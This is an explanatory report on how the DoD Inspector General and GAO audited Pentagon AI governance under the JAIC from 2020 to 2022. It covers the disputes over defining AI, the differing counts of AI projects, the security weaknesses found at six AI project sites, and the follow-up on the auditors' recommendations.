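# Inspector General and GAO oversight of the Pentagon's AI governance in the JAIC period, 2020–2022

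## What was the JAIC, and who checked its work?

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the US Department of Defense's lead office for artificial intelligence (AI) from June 2018 until 2022, when the department merged it into a larger one, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The JAIC had to build AI tools and bring some order to the AI work already going on in the department's components (the military services, defense agencies, combatant commands and all other organisations inside the department). Between 2020 and 2022, the department's own Inspector General and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the department was governing that work.

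### Origin and duties

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC in a memorandum on 27 June 2018 and placed it under the department's Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO), Dana Deasy. According to official testimony from March 2019, held by the National Security Archive, the JAIC was meant to deliver AI faster, widen its effect across the department, and synchronise AI activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that Shanahan told the JAIC to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. He also assigned it National Mission Initiatives, which were large efforts to apply AI to urgent problems shared by the services. The first initiatives dealt with disaster relief and predicting when equipment would need maintenance.

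The legal mandate came nearly seven weeks after the memorandum, when President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 on 13 August 2018. The Congressional Research Service is therefore slightly imprecise in describing the JAIC as established "pursuant to" section 238 of that act. Section 238 gave the Secretary of Defense one year to designate a senior official to coordinate AI development, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). The section assigned the duties to that official, and the JAIC's director did not receive the designation until October 2019.

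The Inspector General's office (DoD OIG) later sorted the JAIC's duties by origin in its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). Section 238 was the source of most of the governing tasks:

- a definition of AI for use within the department;
- a detailed strategic plan for developing AI and moving it into operational use;
- guidance on how to classify information from all the department's AI-related activities;
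- ethical and legal policies for AI, and a policy for overseeing it.

The department's 2018 AI strategy added a central repository of AI tools, a trained workforce and partnerships with companies, universities and allies. The Deputy Secretary added the mission initiatives, a department-wide cloud environment for shared data and tools, and an AI governance framework, meaning the department's rules, standards and assigned responsibilities for directing and overseeing its AI work.

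The JAIC started with 27 positions, which it first filled with staff on loan for up to six months at a time. The Senate confirmed its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (not the Deputy Secretary of the same surname), in December 2018. The department had hoped to launch a provisional JAIC by January 2019 and a fully operational one by October 2019, but missed both dates. The JAIC's budget grew faster than the organisation did. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the second of two reports GAO published under that main title in early 2022, put the budget at $89 million in fiscal 2019, $242.5 million in fiscal 2020 and $278.2 million in fiscal 2021.

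### A new reporting line, then a merger

In January 2021, Congress took the JAIC's director out from under the DoD CIO and had him report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority". The change was made in section 232 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 (U.S. Congress, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*, 2021). The arrangement was to last two years, and the Deputy Secretary could extend it by notifying the congressional defense committees. The same section amended section 238 to add the acquisition of AI to the mandate and to require the Secretary to issue regulations giving the JAIC's director access to the services' data and models. Congress also struck the words "to the degree practicable", which had limited one group of the designated official's duties. A separate section of the act authorized the director to spend up to $75 million on new contracts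 through fiscal 2025.

The JAIC held its new position only briefly. On 8 December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), effective 1 February 2022, and an office of the same name. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* lists the four organisations merged into the office: the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and the Advana data analytics programme. Some were merged more loosely than others. The Chief Data Officer, for instance, continued to report through the DoD CIO because an earlier law required it.

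The CDAO fully replaced the JAIC. Hicks's memoranda, collected in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), name the CDAO's office as the JAIC's successor under section 238 and transfer the JAIC's existing authorities to it. The CDAO therefore inherited anything the watchdogs had asked of the JAIC. It reached full operating capability during 2022, and a senior JAIC official told GAO that the department intended to stand the JAIC down formally by the end of that fiscal year, in September. In August 2025 the department lowered the CDAO a level, placing it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. A month later the department acquired a secondary name, the Department of War, which some recent documents use.

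### The two watchdogs

The Inspector General works inside the department but has legal protection from it. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978 (reproduced in HUD OIG's *IG Act*), an agency's head has general supervision over its inspector general but may not block an audit. Only the President can remove an inspector general, and must tell both houses of Congress why. Inspectors general can also issue subpoenas.

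The Defense Department is a partial exception to the usual independence of inspectors general. The current U.S. Code bars serving members of the armed forces from being its Inspector General and puts the Inspector General under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for certain sensitive audits. The 2010 edition of the Code lists the subjects of these audits, including operational plans, intelligence, and matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, and allows the Secretary to prohibit such an audit. Some military uses of AI would fall within that list.

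GAO is outside the department, in the legislative branch, and its head, the Comptroller General, answers to Congress. Committees often request its work in the report that accompanies a bill. Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to give GAO the records it asks for, with exceptions for some intelligence material, and GAO can sue an agency that refuses. However, the department limits what GAO can publish by deciding which of its information is too sensitive for public release.

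Both watchdogs issue recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them, and the Secretary keeps the authority to run the department. DoD OIG's *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2021) explains how disputes over the Inspector General's recommendations are settled. A disagreement can rise through several levels of management to the Deputy Secretary, whose decision binds everyone, even if it is to do nothing. The Inspector General can then report the disagreement to Congress, either in a semiannual report or, for flagrant problems, in a letter that the Secretary must forward within seven days. GAO's influence also comes through Congress, which writes the department's budget and its laws. Since 2019 Congress has required every agency to state in its annual budget request what it has done about open recommendations from GAO and its inspector general, and in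 January 2021 the department reported on more than 1,900 of them.

The department rarely refused its Inspector General's recommendations outright. On 31 March 2021 it had 1,456 open recommendations, and the two sides had failed to agree on a remedy for 87. Managers had disagreed with 17 of those, and for the other 70 they had either not replied or not addressed the point. Delay was the larger problem, with 191 recommendations open for at least five years. DoD OIG also warned that the department's entries for Congress often differed from its own records, with components describing recommendations as implemented when they had never asked the auditors to close them.

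### How a recommendation travels

The 2020 audit shows the route. The Inspector General's office sent its draft to the components on 30 March 2020. Managers normally have 30 days to answer a draft in writing. They should state whether they agree with each recommendation, what they will do and by when, and they may propose a different remedy. The auditors then print the replies in the final report, respond to them, and give every recommendation one of three labels:

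- *Unresolved*: management has not agreed to act, or has not proposed anything that would fix the problem.
- *Resolved*: management has agreed on a remedy but has not yet shown that it carried the remedy out.
- *Closed*: the auditors have verified the remedy.

The final report of 29 June 2020 made 34 recommendations, which the auditors labelled as shown below. The label most likely to mislead an outsider is "resolved", because work on a resolved recommendation may not have started.

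| Addressee | Total | Unresolved | Resolved | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC director | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Army CIO | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Marine Corps CIO | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Navy CIO | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Air Force CIO | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency, contracting officer | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Strategic Capabilities Office, security director | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **34** | **8** | **23** | **3** |

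The audit made 19 distinct recommendations. The total is higher because the Inspector General's office counts a recommendation once for each component that receives it, and the four service CIOs all received the same five.

The eight recommendations were left unresolved for different reasons. The Navy disputed one finding but never responded to the five recommendations it received. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which runs its own AI project through a contractor, rejected one of the three it received. The DoD CIO, replying for the JAIC, "partially agreed" with two, but the auditors decided that his proposals would not do what they had asked. The auditors closed the other three because they had already confirmed that the safeguards were in place.

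The auditors asked for further comments on the unresolved items within 30 days of publication, by 29 July 2020, and for documents proving completion of the resolved ones within 90 days. Under limits that Congress set in 1996, the Secretary has six months from a report's publication to decide what to do about each finding and twelve months to finish doing it. The only automatic penalty for missing the twelve-month limit is that the Inspector General must list the overdue action in the semiannual report to Congress until someone completes it.

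Auditors usually close a recommendation after reviewing the component's documents or checking the fix on site. They may also close one that is overtaken by events, no longer relevant or not feasible to carry out, so closed recommendations have not always been completed. Occasionally they reopen a recommendation because they find that the documents don't support closing it.

GAO follows a similar procedure but uses fewer labels. It prints the department's comments in the report, then keeps a public web page, such as the one for the March 2022 report, where it marks each recommendation open or closed and explains why in a paragraph.

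### The three reviews

Most of what outsiders know about AI governance in the JAIC's time comes from the Inspector General's audit and two GAO reports. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers weapon systems. A second report with the same title, published six weeks later, covers strategy, inventory and collaboration.

| Review | Published | Origin | Audit period | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
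| Inspector General: AI governance and data protection | 29 June 2020 | Inspector General audit project | April 2019 to March 2020 | Interviews, policy review, a request to components for project data, security checks on six projects |
| GAO: AI for weapon systems | 17 February 2022 | Senate Report 116-236 | January 2021 to February 2022 | Interviews with over 20 department organisations and four companies, document review |
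| GAO: strategy, inventory and collaboration | 30 March 2022 | House Report 116-442 | September 2020 to February 2022 | Review of strategies and plans, interviews, a survey of 39 organisations |

The Inspector General's team originally planned to look for gaps in the governance, protection and ownership rights of the department's AI data and technologies. After starting work, the auditors learned that there was no department-wide governance framework to test, and that components were developing and coordinating AI projects on their own. They therefore dropped ownership rights from the objective and examined only how far the department had got in developing a framework and whether components were protecting AI data against cyber threats. To answer the first question, they interviewed officials in the services, the JAIC, the office of the DoD CIO and several research organisations. They also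 compared their results with a study that the JAIC had commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in December 2019. The public copy of the audit is redacted, most heavily in the parts on security.

GAO's February 2022 report is the most descriptive of the three. The Senate request was about acquiring AI for warfighting, and GAO set out to explain how AI differs from ordinary software, how far along the department's AI for weapon systems was, and what the department was doing about the obstacles. GAO read the department's 2021 AI inventory and interviewed officials, companies, and people who had written outside studies. GAO's page for the report lists no recommendations.

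The March 2022 report was closer to a conventional audit, because GAO measured the department against published criteria. It compared AI strategies and plans with a list of what a comprehensive strategy should contain. It checked the inventory against federal standards for internal control, and the plans for the inventory's next phases against GAO's own guide to Agile, a way of developing software in short, repeated cycles. To assess cooperation between components against a set of leading practices, it surveyed 61 people in 39 organisations and received 54 usable answers (89 percent). The survey recorded officials' opinions of collaboration, which are weaker evidence than a record of what they did together.

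GAO had delivered a sensitive version of this report on 16 February 2022, a day before it published the weapon-systems report. The public version omits details that the department considered sensitive about how the JAIC had compiled its inventory of AI activities and what it planned for the next phases. Both GAO reports came out just after the CDAO opened, and GAO addressed several of the March report's seven recommendations jointly to the JAIC and to a Chief Digital and AI Officer "once established".

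## Why could the department not say what counted as AI, or how many AI projects it had?

Section 238 gave the Secretary of Defense until 13 August 2019 to define AI for use within the department. The department still had no standard definition when DoD OIG finished its audit work in March 2020. Components used their own definitions, and officials in the same component sometimes disagreed about whether a project was AI, so any list of AI projects was doubtful.

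### Five components, five definitions

The law the department started from defines AI in five separate ways in section 238, according to Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. The audit quotes one of them, which covers artificial systems that can work in changing, "unpredictable circumstances" with little human oversight, as well as any system that learns from experience and improves when it receives data.

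The auditors asked the components they visited how they defined AI and printed five answers. The table below gives shortened versions. The last column applies each definition to an example from GAO's February 2022 report: maintenance software that uses rules written by human experts to find the cause of an aircraft malfunction. GAO classes such software as the oldest type of AI. Neither watchdog ran this test, and the results are only an interpretation of the wording.

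| Source of the definition | What counts as AI | Does the maintenance software count? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 238, as the audit quotes it | Systems that handle unpredictable circumstances without much oversight, or that learn from data | Probably not |
| Army AI Task Force | Automated systems that learn on their own and perform multiple tasks using machine learning | No |
| Navy AI portfolio lead | Computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as speech recognition or translation | Probably |
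| Air Force AI annex (2019) | Machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, including the software behind autonomous physical systems | Probably |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency, data science office (not formally approved) | Systems that solve problems without explicit programming for the task, and adapt to new situations | No |
| Strategic Capabilities Office, portfolio leader | "The rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making" | Yes |

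The Army's definition is the strictest. It requires multiple tasks, so a system that only learned to recognise tanks in photographs would not meet it. The Strategic Capabilities Office's definition doesn't mention a machine, so a fast human analyst with good reference material would meet it.

A written definition did not guarantee agreement within a component either. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager classed a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's manager told the auditors that it was an autonomy project with predefined flight formations, not AI. The Air Force annex supports the technical manager, since it counts the software behind autonomous physical systems as AI. The statutory wording could support either of them. A missile in flight has little human oversight, which points towards AI, but a formation fixed in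 advance is not obviously a response to unpredictable circumstances, and nothing in the audit suggests that the missile learned from data.

The auditors found a different kind of disagreement at the Office of Naval Research. A contractor there identified an unmanned vehicle project as AI. The office's AI portfolio lead agreed that the vehicle used AI to identify images from its sensors, but considered it an autonomy project. They disagreed about how much AI a project must contain to count as an AI project. Settling that requires a rule for counting projects as well as a definition of AI.

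### Would a single definition have helped?

DoD OIG recommended that the JAIC adopt a standard definition of AI and update it at least once a year. The auditors argued that a definition would, at a minimum, help the department account for its AI investments and then govern them. Without one, oversight would cover some projects and miss similar ones elsewhere.

RAND had reached the opposite view in its December 2019 study. According to the auditors, RAND concluded that a definition would not help the department identify its AI investments or assess its need for AI talent, because the technology was changing quickly and its future uses were hard to predict. RAND's short summary of the study, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that dozens of interviews produced no consensus on a definition.

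That lack of consensus is good evidence that the department would have struggled to agree on a definition, but weaker evidence that a definition would have been useless, since officials can apply a counting rule they would not have chosen. The speed of change is a reason to revise a definition regularly, which the auditors had already proposed. RAND also recommended that the JAIC review the department's AI investments once or twice a year, and reviewers need some rule about what to include. The Navy vehicle does support part of RAND's doubt, because even a perfect definition of AI would not have settled whether to count that project.

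The DoD CIO, answering for the JAIC, "partially agreed" with the auditors. He accepted that a common definition mattered, especially for tracking investments, but said the department already had one. In January 2019 the JAIC had recommended the definition in the department's 2018 AI strategy, which describes AI as machines doing work that normally requires human intelligence. The AI Executive Steering Group, a body of senior leaders, had agreed. The CIO argued that changing the definition would be counterproductive and that the steering group was best placed to decide whether and when to update it. He also cited RAND's conclusion that enforcing a definition across the department would probably be neither feasible nor helpful.

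The auditors pointed out that those positions are hard to reconcile. If a common definition was useful, RAND's conclusion was a reason to doubt the CIO's own choice. The auditors also made a more practical objection, that neither the CIO nor the JAIC had told the components about the decision. The audit's timeline suggests that one reason was how late the decision came. The JAIC was still circulating a draft memorandum to create the steering group in November 2019, so the group is unlikely to have endorsed the January recommendation much before the end of that year.

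The CIO had a better case than the auditors allowed in one respect, because two of the five components were already working with something like the chosen definition, even if nobody had formally sent it to them. The Air Force wrote its annex to accompany the 2018 strategy, and its definition is almost the same as the strategy's. The Navy's definition is close in substance. The other three components, including the Army, were not using a similar definition.

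Two components asked for a definition with tiers, for different reasons. The Navy's Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Information Warfare warned that a single definition could be too broad, and suggested dividing the definition into types according to how people would use the AI. He wanted it to be detailed enough for the services to apply if the department meant to use it for oversight or funding. The auditors agreed with him about the breadth and the detail. His proposal comes closest to solving the problem of the unmanned vehicle, because a tier could cover systems in which AI is only one part.

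The Defense Threat Reduction Agency was worried about cost. Its research and development official feared that a single definition of AI would force components and contractors to apply every security standard to every AI project, however small. The auditors rightly rejected this argument. Under existing federal security guidance, organisations should fit their controls to the mission and the risk, so calling a small research project "AI" would not by itself require every control.

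The auditors left the recommendation unresolved in the final report and asked the JAIC to explain how it would develop a definition.

### From a chosen definition to a shared vocabulary

DoD OIG had apparently closed four of the audit's seven recommendations to the JAIC by 31 March 2021. One concerned the definition of AI, one the security classification guide, and two the inventory. DoD OIG's list of open recommendations on that date included only the other three, all under the DoD CIO. They concerned a central repository, legal and privacy standards, and a strategy for collaboration. The JAIC had moved under the Deputy Secretary two months earlier, but the only item from the audit on the Deputy Secretary's pages was about monitoring a contractor's network. The list does not explain why the four are absent.

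If the auditors closed the first of these because the department had settled on the strategy's definition, the decision had not reached most of the people doing the work. GAO asked about definitions in the survey it ran between June and October 2021, and got these answers:

| Definition in use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | 50% |
| The department's 2018 AI strategy | 24% |
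| Another strategy or guidance document | 13% |
| The organisation's own | 9% |

The most popular definition came from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a law then less than a year old that coordinates AI research across the federal government. Congress had passed it as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, giving officials one more definition to choose from. GAO described the situation differently from the Inspector General. In its view, the department had established a definition in 2018 but was failing to use it consistently. By either account, officials who compared their AI projects could not assume that they meant the same thing by "AI".

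GAO therefore recommended in March 2022 that the Deputy Secretary set a timeline and issue guidance for establishing common AI terms. The department agreed and said it would adopt a common definition after completing its next AI strategy, which it expected to do that year. The JAIC was also working with the Chief Data Officer and the intelligence agencies on a uniform vocabulary, so that organisations would label their data the same way.

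GAO eventually accepted the *Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Lexicon*, a memorandum that the CDAO issued on 1 September 2023, and closed the recommendation. According to GAO, the memorandum aligned the department's data management terms with a lexicon from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. For AI terms, officials said they would build on a glossary that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published that March.

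This met a request for guidance on terminology, but it is weak evidence that the department had a shared definition. GAO based its explanation partly on what officials said they would do about AI terms, and it does not report asking components again which definition they used. In a 2024 evaluation, the Inspector General again asked the department to put AI terms into formal policy.

### Three counts of AI projects

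The uncertainty over definitions made the counts uncertain too. The department's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office began the first count in April 2018, before the JAIC existed, by asking components for their AI projects. The list the Inspector General's team received in March 2019 contained 456 projects, ranging from unclassified to Secret. It was nearly a year old, and some of the projects had ended. The auditors judged it not reliable enough to show how many AI projects the department had.

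They then sent their own request to 23 components, asking them to check the names, descriptions, funding and contacts on the list. The resulting count was 446 projects in 18 components as of April 2019. This second figure is a correction of the first, not an independent count. The difference of ten is a net figure, so many more projects may have been added and removed.

The corrected list still had errors. To choose projects for their security checks, the auditors sorted the entries into six groups, put each group in random order and took the first project from each. When they contacted the project managers, they found that some projects did not meet the statutory definition of AI, although components had confirmed them as AI, and that others held no department data. The auditors moved down the list until they found suitable projects. They did not report how many they rejected, and their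 sample was too small to estimate an error rate for all 446 projects.

The third count followed an instruction from Congress. In December 2020, legislators concerned about poor coordination among the department's many AI programmes gave the JAIC 120 days to produce an inventory. They wanted to see the funding for each programme, its partners in industry and universities, and the organisations expected to take over the finished technology. The JAIC delivered a first version in April 2021 with 685 entries, which GAO broke down by component and type of funding:

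| Component | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other components | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| **All** | **602** | **83** | **685** |

GAO's February report calls these entries "projects", but the March report describes them more exactly as "project and line item accounts that include AI-related activities". Each budget account in which the JAIC found AI might hold several pieces of AI work, or one small piece inside a large programme. The Air Force's low total therefore does not show that it was doing a third as much AI work as the Army.

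The JAIC had also changed how it decided what to include. It followed the advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, and sorted the work into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling". The department considered the exact definitions sensitive, and GAO left them out of its public report. Judging by the names, the scheme resembles the tiers the Navy had asked for, and the vehicle with image recognition would probably have counted as AI enabled.

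The inventory omitted all classified projects and everything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, which fund current operations, equipment upkeep and civilian salaries. The omissions included the JAIC's own operating budget. These gaps arose because the JAIC built the inventory by using computers to analyse budget documents, and the documents for those two categories were not fully machine-readable. JAIC officials expected to find more projects there but could not estimate how many.

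The JAIC also could not say what the 685 entries cost, because AI is usually one part of a larger programme and the budget does not show that part separately. The documents often did not show what the AI was for or which projects addressed similar problems. The last gap was serious because Congress had asked for the inventory out of concern about coordination.

The figures 456, 446 and 685 are not comparable enough to show a trend. The first two are projects that components reported when asked, using whatever definition they preferred, and the original list included some Secret work. The third counts unclassified budget accounts, selected under new categories. Even so, AI work in the department may well have grown between 2019 and 2021.

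### A plan for an inventory

The 2020 audit had recommended that the JAIC establish a baseline inventory of current AI projects and set up a regular process for tracking them, with components checking the results. The DoD CIO agreed to both recommendations. He said that the JAIC had worked with the cost-assessment office on a baseline in 2019, that RAND had verified it, and that the audit had refined it further. The JAIC would review AI projects with all components twice a year, starting in mid-2020.

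RAND's verification was less independent than it sounds, because RAND reviewed the department's AI investments using figures from the cost-assessment office, whose earlier list the auditors found unreliable. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a later copy of the RAND study, Tarraf (2020) thanks the office for supplying the raw data from its calls for the 2019 and 2020 budgets.

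The CIO also pointed to August 2019 guidance that required components to report AI investments in the annual budget exhibit for information technology and cyberspace. But only 135 of the 685 entries in the later inventory had appeared in the fiscal 2021 information technology budget. The reporting rules exempted work embedded in weapon systems and in several other kinds of programme, where a military department would expect to find much of its AI.

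DoD OIG had said it would close the two recommendations when it received the refined baseline, an account of how the JAIC had checked it, and the results of the first review. By the end of March 2021, neither recommendation was on the list of open recommendations. The following month, the JAIC told Congress that its new inventory was better than its earlier efforts but still not comprehensive. DoD OIG had apparently closed the recommendations before the department had a complete list of its AI projects.

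To fill the gaps, the JAIC was building a database, the AI Inventory Portfolio Analytics Tool, on the department's Advana analytics system, and expected to keep refining it for two to three years. GAO found that the contractor's October 2021 plan ended in December of that year. The plan gave delivery dates without showing how long the tasks would take, and it left out some of the work needed to complete the inventory. The official in charge of the project warned that the next submission to Congress might be incomplete too. GAO recommended a plan covering all the requirements, activities and milestones.

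The department agreed to GAO's recommendation that it develop a plan, but postponed the work until the CDAO was fully operating. CDAO officials then promised a plan by the end of 2022. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the White House's Office of Management and Budget asked the department how it would capture its AI investments. The department's reply included a plan with durations and estimated completion dates, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO did not mention a finished inventory or a new total in its explanation.

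## How well did the department protect and share its AI data?

The Inspector General's auditors found security weaknesses at all six AI projects they tested for the 2020 audit. The department also had no guide to classifying AI data, no legal or privacy standards specific to AI, and no common repository for data and tools. It later built a shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, but had stopped supporting it by September 2025.

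### Six projects out of 446

DoD OIG randomly selected the six projects from the suitable ones on its corrected list, one from each of six groups: the four services, the defense agencies and field activities, and research and academia. Each service ran the site selected from its group. The other two sites belonged to contractors, one working for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and one for the Strategic Capabilities Office.

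The random order kept the auditors from choosing convenient sites, but six sites are not enough to estimate a rate for the whole department. The auditors took one project from each group, regardless of the group's size, so the results do not show how much security varied within the Army or the Navy. The general in charge of the Army site objected that his project, with 5.5 full-time positions and another 1.5 for system administration, might not represent the Army.

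Still, the sample makes it unlikely that weaknesses were rare. If half the eligible projects in each group had no weaknesses, the chance of finding weaknesses at all six sites would have been 1 in 64.

### What the auditors found

The auditors checked the sites against the department's own rules and two National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publications. SP 800-53 lists security controls for federal systems, and SP 800-171 covers contractors' systems that hold sensitive government information.

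| Weakness | Components | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication (two or more proofs of identity) or strong passwords not consistently used | Marine Corps, Air Force | Threat Reduction Agency's |
| Virus scans left out subfolders | None | Strategic Capabilities Office's |
| No scans for network vulnerabilities | None | Threat Reduction Agency's |
| User activity not monitored | Army, Marine Corps | Strategic Capabilities Office's |
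| Systems did not lock properly after inactivity | Air Force | Both |
| Insufficient physical security | Army, Marine Corps, Navy | Both |

The Marine Corps site had the most weaknesses of the four components. Its chief analyst told the auditors that the network faced no external or internal threats, because it was not connected to the internet and he trusted the people on the project. The auditors pointed out that authorised staff can also steal or sabotage data. They had found the master key to the server room unattended on a desk. Anyone holding it could bypass the card reader on the door. The analyst said he had forgotten to put the key back in its safe.

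Some of the contractors' failures were simple mistakes. The Strategic Capabilities Office's contractor had set its workstations to lock after 15 minutes, but they didn't lock, and its system administrator had never checked. He was also unsure whether the antivirus software could scan subfolders. The contractor fixed the locks during the auditors' visit and the scans soon afterwards. The Threat Reduction Agency's contractor was not scanning for vulnerabilities because it had set no date for installing the scanning software on its workstations.

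These are ordinary controls that any office with sensitive files needs, and the DoD CIO had said in 2018 that basic "cyber hygiene" would prevent most incidents. The auditors did not test whether anyone could steal a trained model, corrupt its training data or fool it with misleading inputs. The director of the Army's AI Task Force raised this gap in his comments on the draft, warning that attackers could reverse-engineer a model to find its vulnerabilities and aspects of the data behind it. He wanted the JAIC to work with NIST on protections for weaknesses that ordinary information technology does not have, and to set different levels of protection for different cases, such as a university partner and a system in the field.

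The auditors agreed that the department needed overarching guidance, but replied that a security classification guide should address his concerns. That answered them only in part, because a classification guide specifies which information to protect and how to mark it but cannot stop an adversary from feeding a deployed model deceptive images.

### Who was supposed to check?

The auditors attributed the components' weaknesses to the lack, at all four, of any process for continuously monitoring whether controls worked or for assessing what harm a missing control might cause. For the contractors' weaknesses, they blamed the contracting offices, which had not verified compliance with SP 800-171 before awarding the work or while it was under way. The Inspector General's office had reported the same failure by contracting offices in July 2019, in an audit of contractors' networks that was not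 limited to AI.

Responsibility for those checks was unclear in practice. The Threat Reduction Agency argued that contracting officers lacked the skills to judge the effects of losing data, and that program managers should do it. Its technical staff added that the agency's cybersecurity office had neither the mandate nor the resources to inspect every contractor's systems. The auditors accepted part of this, but noted that they had asked contracting officers to act with the offices that needed the work. In the other case, the Strategic Capabilities Office could not award contracts itself, so the Department of the Interior had awarded the agreement on its behalf. The auditors therefore redirected their recommendations from a contracting officer to the Strategic Capabilities Office's security director.

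A later review shows that the department could supervise AI contractors closely. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement for Project Maven, which uses AI to identify objects in images and video. The review found that officials had monitored all five properly. They met the contractors every week, reviewed spending in detail and inspected the algorithms' performance after each round of testing.

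However, the Maven team had not written down its methods, so they could have disappeared when staff left or the project moved to a new owner. The team produced written procedures before the report came out, and the Inspector General's office closed its recommendation that the team do so. A second recommendation, that the acquisition office consider using Maven's methods elsewhere, was resolved but still open at publication. The review covered contract management and did not include tests of the contractors' network security.

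### Were the controls required?

The Army and the Air Force agreed to the recommendations, but officials at their sites argued that the data did not need the protection the auditors wanted. The Air Force Research Laboratory was using open-source data on a network outside the department. Its system administrator said that if the data became sensitive, the project would move to a secure research network. The auditors confirmed that this network required multifactor authentication.

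The Army's project also used open-source data. According to the Army general, the auditors had said at the end of their visit that the weaknesses would be items for consideration and would not become findings until the site handled classified data. The auditors replied that the Army project could later use classified or controlled data, and that the Air Force's data could become sensitive as the project grew. They did not address the general's account of their earlier remarks.

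The argument from open-source data is reasonable for secrecy but weaker for tampering, because someone who alters public data on an unprotected system can still damage the model trained on it. The auditors did not make that point and relied mainly on what the projects might do in future.

The Navy and the Strategic Capabilities Office disputed a physical security control. The public copy of the audit redacts the control's name, but a remark about grainy images at the Army site suggests it was video surveillance. The Navy said the control was an optional enhancement in SP 800-53 and was not required for its systems' security category or by department or Navy policy. The auditors answered that, under department policy, organisations should add controls where local conditions and risk assessments warrant them.

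The Navy had the better argument on this point. The auditors cited no risk assessment showing that the site needed more than the baseline, and they wrote that monitoring would become necessary once the project started using department data. The project lead said it was using none when the auditors visited. The auditors' rule was to exclude projects without department data, so the Navy site arguably did not belong in the sample.

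The Strategic Capabilities Office's case was more mixed. It said that adding the control was not worth the money, citing its round-the-clock guards, badge readers that recorded each entry, and double-locked doors. The auditors were worried about insiders, because a patrol could miss an incident in an area it had just left, and badge records would not show someone who had entered without using a card. They said the office could instead have its chief information officer sign a document accepting the risk. That was a fair compromise, since it would have made someone accountable for the decision without forcing the office to buy anything.

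### What became of the security recommendations

In response to all five of its recommendations, the Air Force promised to send officials a memorandum by 1 July 2020 reminding them to follow existing security guidance. The Army cited an April 2019 regulation that already required the controls. That regulation was in force when the auditors found the weaknesses, so it had evidently not prevented them. The auditors considered both services' recommendations resolved, but asked the Army for evidence that people were following the regulation.

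In October 2025, DoD OIG still listed three of the audit's recommendations as open. They covered passwords and multifactor authentication, activity monitoring, and the security of server rooms and keys. DoD OIG did not name the component responsible, but it was probably the Marine Corps, because the auditors left the same three recommendations open for that service in 2020 after closing its other two. The open recommendations' reference numbers also end in 2, and the Marine Corps is second in the auditors' list of services that received them.

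By the same reading, numbers ending in 4 belong to the Air Force. In May 2024 DoD OIG listed at least three of these as open, covering activity monitoring, automatic locking and server rooms. None was on the October 2025 list, so the auditors had probably closed them by then. An undated entry also lists the Air Force's password item as open, so it is less clear whether that one was closed.

The weaknesses may have been fixed even though the recommendations remained open. The Marine Corps said in 2020 that it had already introduced strong passwords and daily monitoring at the site, and that it kept the master key in a safe when not in use. To close the three recommendations, the auditors wanted modest proof, such as a copy of the system's password settings, some monitoring notes and written confirmation that the server room was secure. Either the Marine Corps did not supply that proof in five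 years, or the auditors found it insufficient.

### When does public data become military data?

The dispute over open-source data exposed a gap in the rules. The lead engineer on the Army project told the auditors that his biggest governance problem was the lack of a security classification guide, which states what information about a subject is classified and at what level. He found it hard to tell when publicly available information used to develop AI became department data and needed more protection. Without an answer, his site and the auditors could not easily settle whether the site's controls were adequate.

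The auditors recommended a guide covering data "used and produced" for AI projects. The DoD CIO asked them to delete "used and". He said that when the JAIC used another organisation's data, it would follow that organisation's classification rules unless it had explicitly modified the data. He also said the JAIC was already writing a guide, based on one Project Maven developed in 2017, and that the Secretary had given the JAIC's director authority to classify information up to top secret.

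The auditors rejected the change and left the recommendation unresolved, noting that Section 238 required guidance for all of the department's AI-related activities. The CIO was reasonably concerned about overriding the organisations that owned the data, but the auditors were asking for a baseline that components could use to write their own guides, which would have left room for the owners' rules. A guide limited to the JAIC's own products would not have helped the Army engineer.

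The auditors had apparently closed this recommendation by the end of March 2021, with no public explanation of whether the JAIC had widened its guide. In November 2023, the department's new AI strategy still directed components to review their own policies on classification and on combining data, according to GAO.

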